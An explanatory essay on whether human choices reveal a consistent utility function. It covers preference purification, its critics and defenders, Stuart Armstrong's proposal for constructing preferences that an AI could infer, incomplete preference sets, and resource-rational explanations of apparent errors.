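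Sometimes it is clear what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Households often fail to choose the cheapest of several suppliers of identical energy, and it is safe to assume that they would like to pay less. But *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* also describes an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler with coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether students already have the mug, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

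In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for cases where one person has to decide for another. Their example is a doctor treating an unconscious patient who previously gave inconsistent answers to questions about medical risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the patient's decision weights with the true probabilities and removes any extra weight on losses.

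We can apply this method to the earlier example of someone who preferred 16 francs for sure to an 80% chance of 21 francs because she treated the 80% as 70%. With the true probability, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 21 = 16.8 francs, so according to the method she really prefers the gamble. Her other choice, a 20% chance of 21 francs over a 25% chance of 16, stays the same, because the first is worth 4.2 francs and the second is worth 4.

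Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden ask where her error was. The experimenter told her that the chance was 80%, and she would say so if anyone asked, so she had no false belief even though she behaved as if she did. They argue that expected utility theory approximates the choices people make, not the reasoning behind them. The only reason for calling her first choice a mistake is that it doesn't fit the theory, so a descriptive idealisation has turned into a normative one.

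They think purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists have not found such an agent. System 2, the slow, reflective kind of thinking in Kahneman's account of the mind, is one candidate, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself. It evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems mainly to support it.

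Better reasoning might not give a person a utility function. Suppose a man called Joe chooses whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing in his reasoning determines how much enjoyment that improvement in health is worth, he makes no mistake by choosing the more prominent option, as Joe does.

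Leonard Savage corrected his own preferences, which seems to support the defenders of purification. In one version of the Allais choices, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide the prizes. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. The other 11 offered him either $500,000 for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

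Savage resolved the conflict by trusting this new comparison more than one of his original choices. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they doubt that it was the only correct way, since someone else might trust the original choices more. And Savage changed his mind because he accepted the axioms, so we can't infer from his example what a person who has never heard of them really prefers.

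### Replies from the defenders

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He argues that we can sometimes identify them from ordinary facts about a person, without assuming a second, more rational agent inside that person. If Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that he would really rather have fruit.

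Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in 'On the Econ within', reply that Joe's regrets may depend on the situation too. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating cake. In the cafeteria, he might just as well regret bringing too little money to buy it. He cares about both his health and small pleasures, but he weighs them differently in the two places. Asking him which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer might also depend on where he is. Hausman's inference is still reasonable for someone who regrets the cake wherever we ask him, so how often it works depends on how consistent people's regrets are.

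Another defence is to redefine Joe's purified preferences as those of an imaginary person whose attitudes are consistent with each other but otherwise as close as possible to Joe's. No inner agent has to produce them. But if one consistent version of Joe prefers cake, another prefers fruit, and both are equally close to the real Joe, this definition doesn't determine whose preferences to use.

Bernheim defends a more modest kind of correction. In his example, Norma likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. A red box contains apples and a yellow box contains pears, but she misremembers and chooses the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. Her choice is a mistake by her own standards. Bernheim would disregard choices that rest on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to, and respect the rest even if they conflict with one another. He regards "true preferences"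 as a fiction and finds it more plausible that people construct their preferences when they need them.

Bernheim's approach works well for Norma because she can be wrong about what is in the boxes. With the mug or the cake, people may know all the relevant facts and still weigh them differently on different occasions. Correcting false beliefs would remove some of the inconsistencies in people's choices, but not those that come from weighing the same facts differently.

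### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong has proposed constructing a utility function instead of discovering one. He and Mindermann had shown that we can't distinguish what people want from their mistakes by their behaviour alone. In a 2019 research agenda, he suggests that an AI could do most of the work of inferring human preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him for its podcast, people would have to supply the right assumptions and the procedure for combining the preferences.

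The procedure starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes them as simple comparisons, such as "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The procedure sorts them into levels, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down. The results at each level can change how it combines the next. It ends with a utility function over world-histories, the complete courses the world might take.

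Joe's conflict provides a simplified example. When he thinks about his health, he prefers fruit to cake with a strength of 4. When he smells the cake, he prefers cake to fruit with a strength of 3. If the second preference counts w times as much as the first, the combined result is

U(fruit) − U(cake) = 4 − 3w

Fruit scores higher than cake if w is 1, but lower if w is 1.5. To set w, we can look at Joe's preferences about his preferences. In a strict mood, he thinks his cravings should count half as much as his health, so w would be 0.5. In a relaxed mood, he thinks life needs more spontaneity and his cravings should count twice as much as his health, so w would be 2. If the two moods count equally, w is 1.25 and fruit scores 0.25 higher. If the relaxed mood counts for 60%, w is 1.4 and cake scores 0.2 higher. Joe may have an opinion about which mood to trust, but we would have to weight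 that opinion too, and somebody else will have to choose the weights when he eventually runs out of opinions.

Assigning strengths of 4 and 3 also assumes that we can measure a craving and a concern for health on the same scale. The argument about utility functions is meant, in part, to establish whether people have such a scale.

Partial preferences can also be circular. In *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. She would rank Perth above Melbourne, Darwin above Perth, and Melbourne above Darwin. Suppose she prefers each city to the last by 1 point. No set of utilities can satisfy all three comparisons, but we could choose the ones that minimise the total squared error. If the comparisons count equally, all three cities get the same utility. If the comparison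 between Melbourne and Darwin counts half as much as the others, Darwin ranks highest with 0.5, followed by Perth with 0.25 and Melbourne with 0.

It would be a mistake to describe the procedure's result as the utility function Joe had all along, because many other functions fit the facts about him equally well, and the result depends on weights that he did not supply. The procedure may still be a good way to decide how to treat him, and its result could be consistent and stable.

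### Keeping more than one utility function

If several sets of weights are equally reasonable, we could keep all the utility functions they produce. A person then prefers A to B only if every function ranks A higher. Suppose a student can't decide between law and music. One function gives law 10 and music 8, and the other reverses these scores. An extra £10 for either career doesn't settle the choice, because it adds only 0.01 to that career's utility in both functions. The same is true of the choice between losing your hearing and losing your ability to walk.

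Her preferences are incomplete, but they can still meet the weaker requirement that someone could fill in the gaps without violating the other axioms. Some gaps may be permanent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions do not account for the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

Bernheim applies a similar idea to choices. He leaves out choices based on misunderstandings, then counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone will pay $3 for an object in one situation and $5 in another, he concludes that it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person and does not try to narrow the range.

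It is more honest to use a set of utility functions than to pick one figure arbitrarily, but the set predicts less. If a student would pay $16 for a keyboard after seeing one number and $56 after seeing another, a set that allows both prices barely helps predict whether he will buy it for $30.

It is also unclear how someone with a set of utility functions should choose. A popular rule lets her take any option that is best according to at least one of them, but a series of choices that follow this rule can leave her worse off according to all of them. Suppose the student has an offer of law plus £10. The rule lets her swap it for music, and later swap music for law without the £10. She could avoid this loss by taking her earlier choices into account, so the rule needs to cover whole plans as well as single choices.

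Schwarz describes a similar problem for sets of probabilities. One bet wins £1.40 if a claim is true and loses £1 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 20% to 80% may turn down both, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit of 40p.

### Sensible economies of effort

Resource-rational analysis, which Thomas Griffiths and other cognitive scientists have developed, can keep a single utility function and explain departures from it by the cost of thinking. It judges a way of making decisions by

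expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the time and effort

Suppose a shopper's usual yoghurt is worth 5 to her, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 3 or 6. If she read reviews, she would know which to buy, and would get 6 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 5.5. If the time and effort of reading them reduced that by 1, she would average only 4.5, so she should buy her usual yoghurt. If she were choosing a flat and the values were 100 times as large, but reading reviews took the same effort, she would average 549 by reading them and 500 by not reading them.

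An observer who ignored the effort of choosing might wrongly conclude that the shopper doesn't want the best yoghurt. Schwarz gives a clearer example. Suppose someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You could earn the money by saying "181 and 457", but you will almost certainly fail even if you want it.

Schwarz uses the same idea to explain Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle. An urn contains 100 red balls and 200 others, which are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet £1,000 on red than on green, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue", which suggests they think green is more likely. Both times, they choose the bet with known odds. Schwarz suggests that a preference for known odds saves the effort of estimating unknown ones. The bets in each pair look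 about equally good at a glance, and the preference breaks the tie. However, someone with a set of probabilities could also permissibly make both choices, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

An analyst could explain almost any choice by assuming that thinking is as burdensome as the explanation requires, so the burden needs an independent measure, such as how much people would pay to avoid a difficult calculation. The theory also predicts that people should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as long as extra thought would help. Preference reversals don't fit this prediction well, because Grether and Plott found no fewer of them when people played for real money, though the sums may have been too small to justify much extra thought. Even if the theory explains a mistake well, it takes the values of the options as given. A shopper could economise sensibly on effort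 even if she worked out afresh what each yoghurt was worth to her on every visit and reached a different answer each time.
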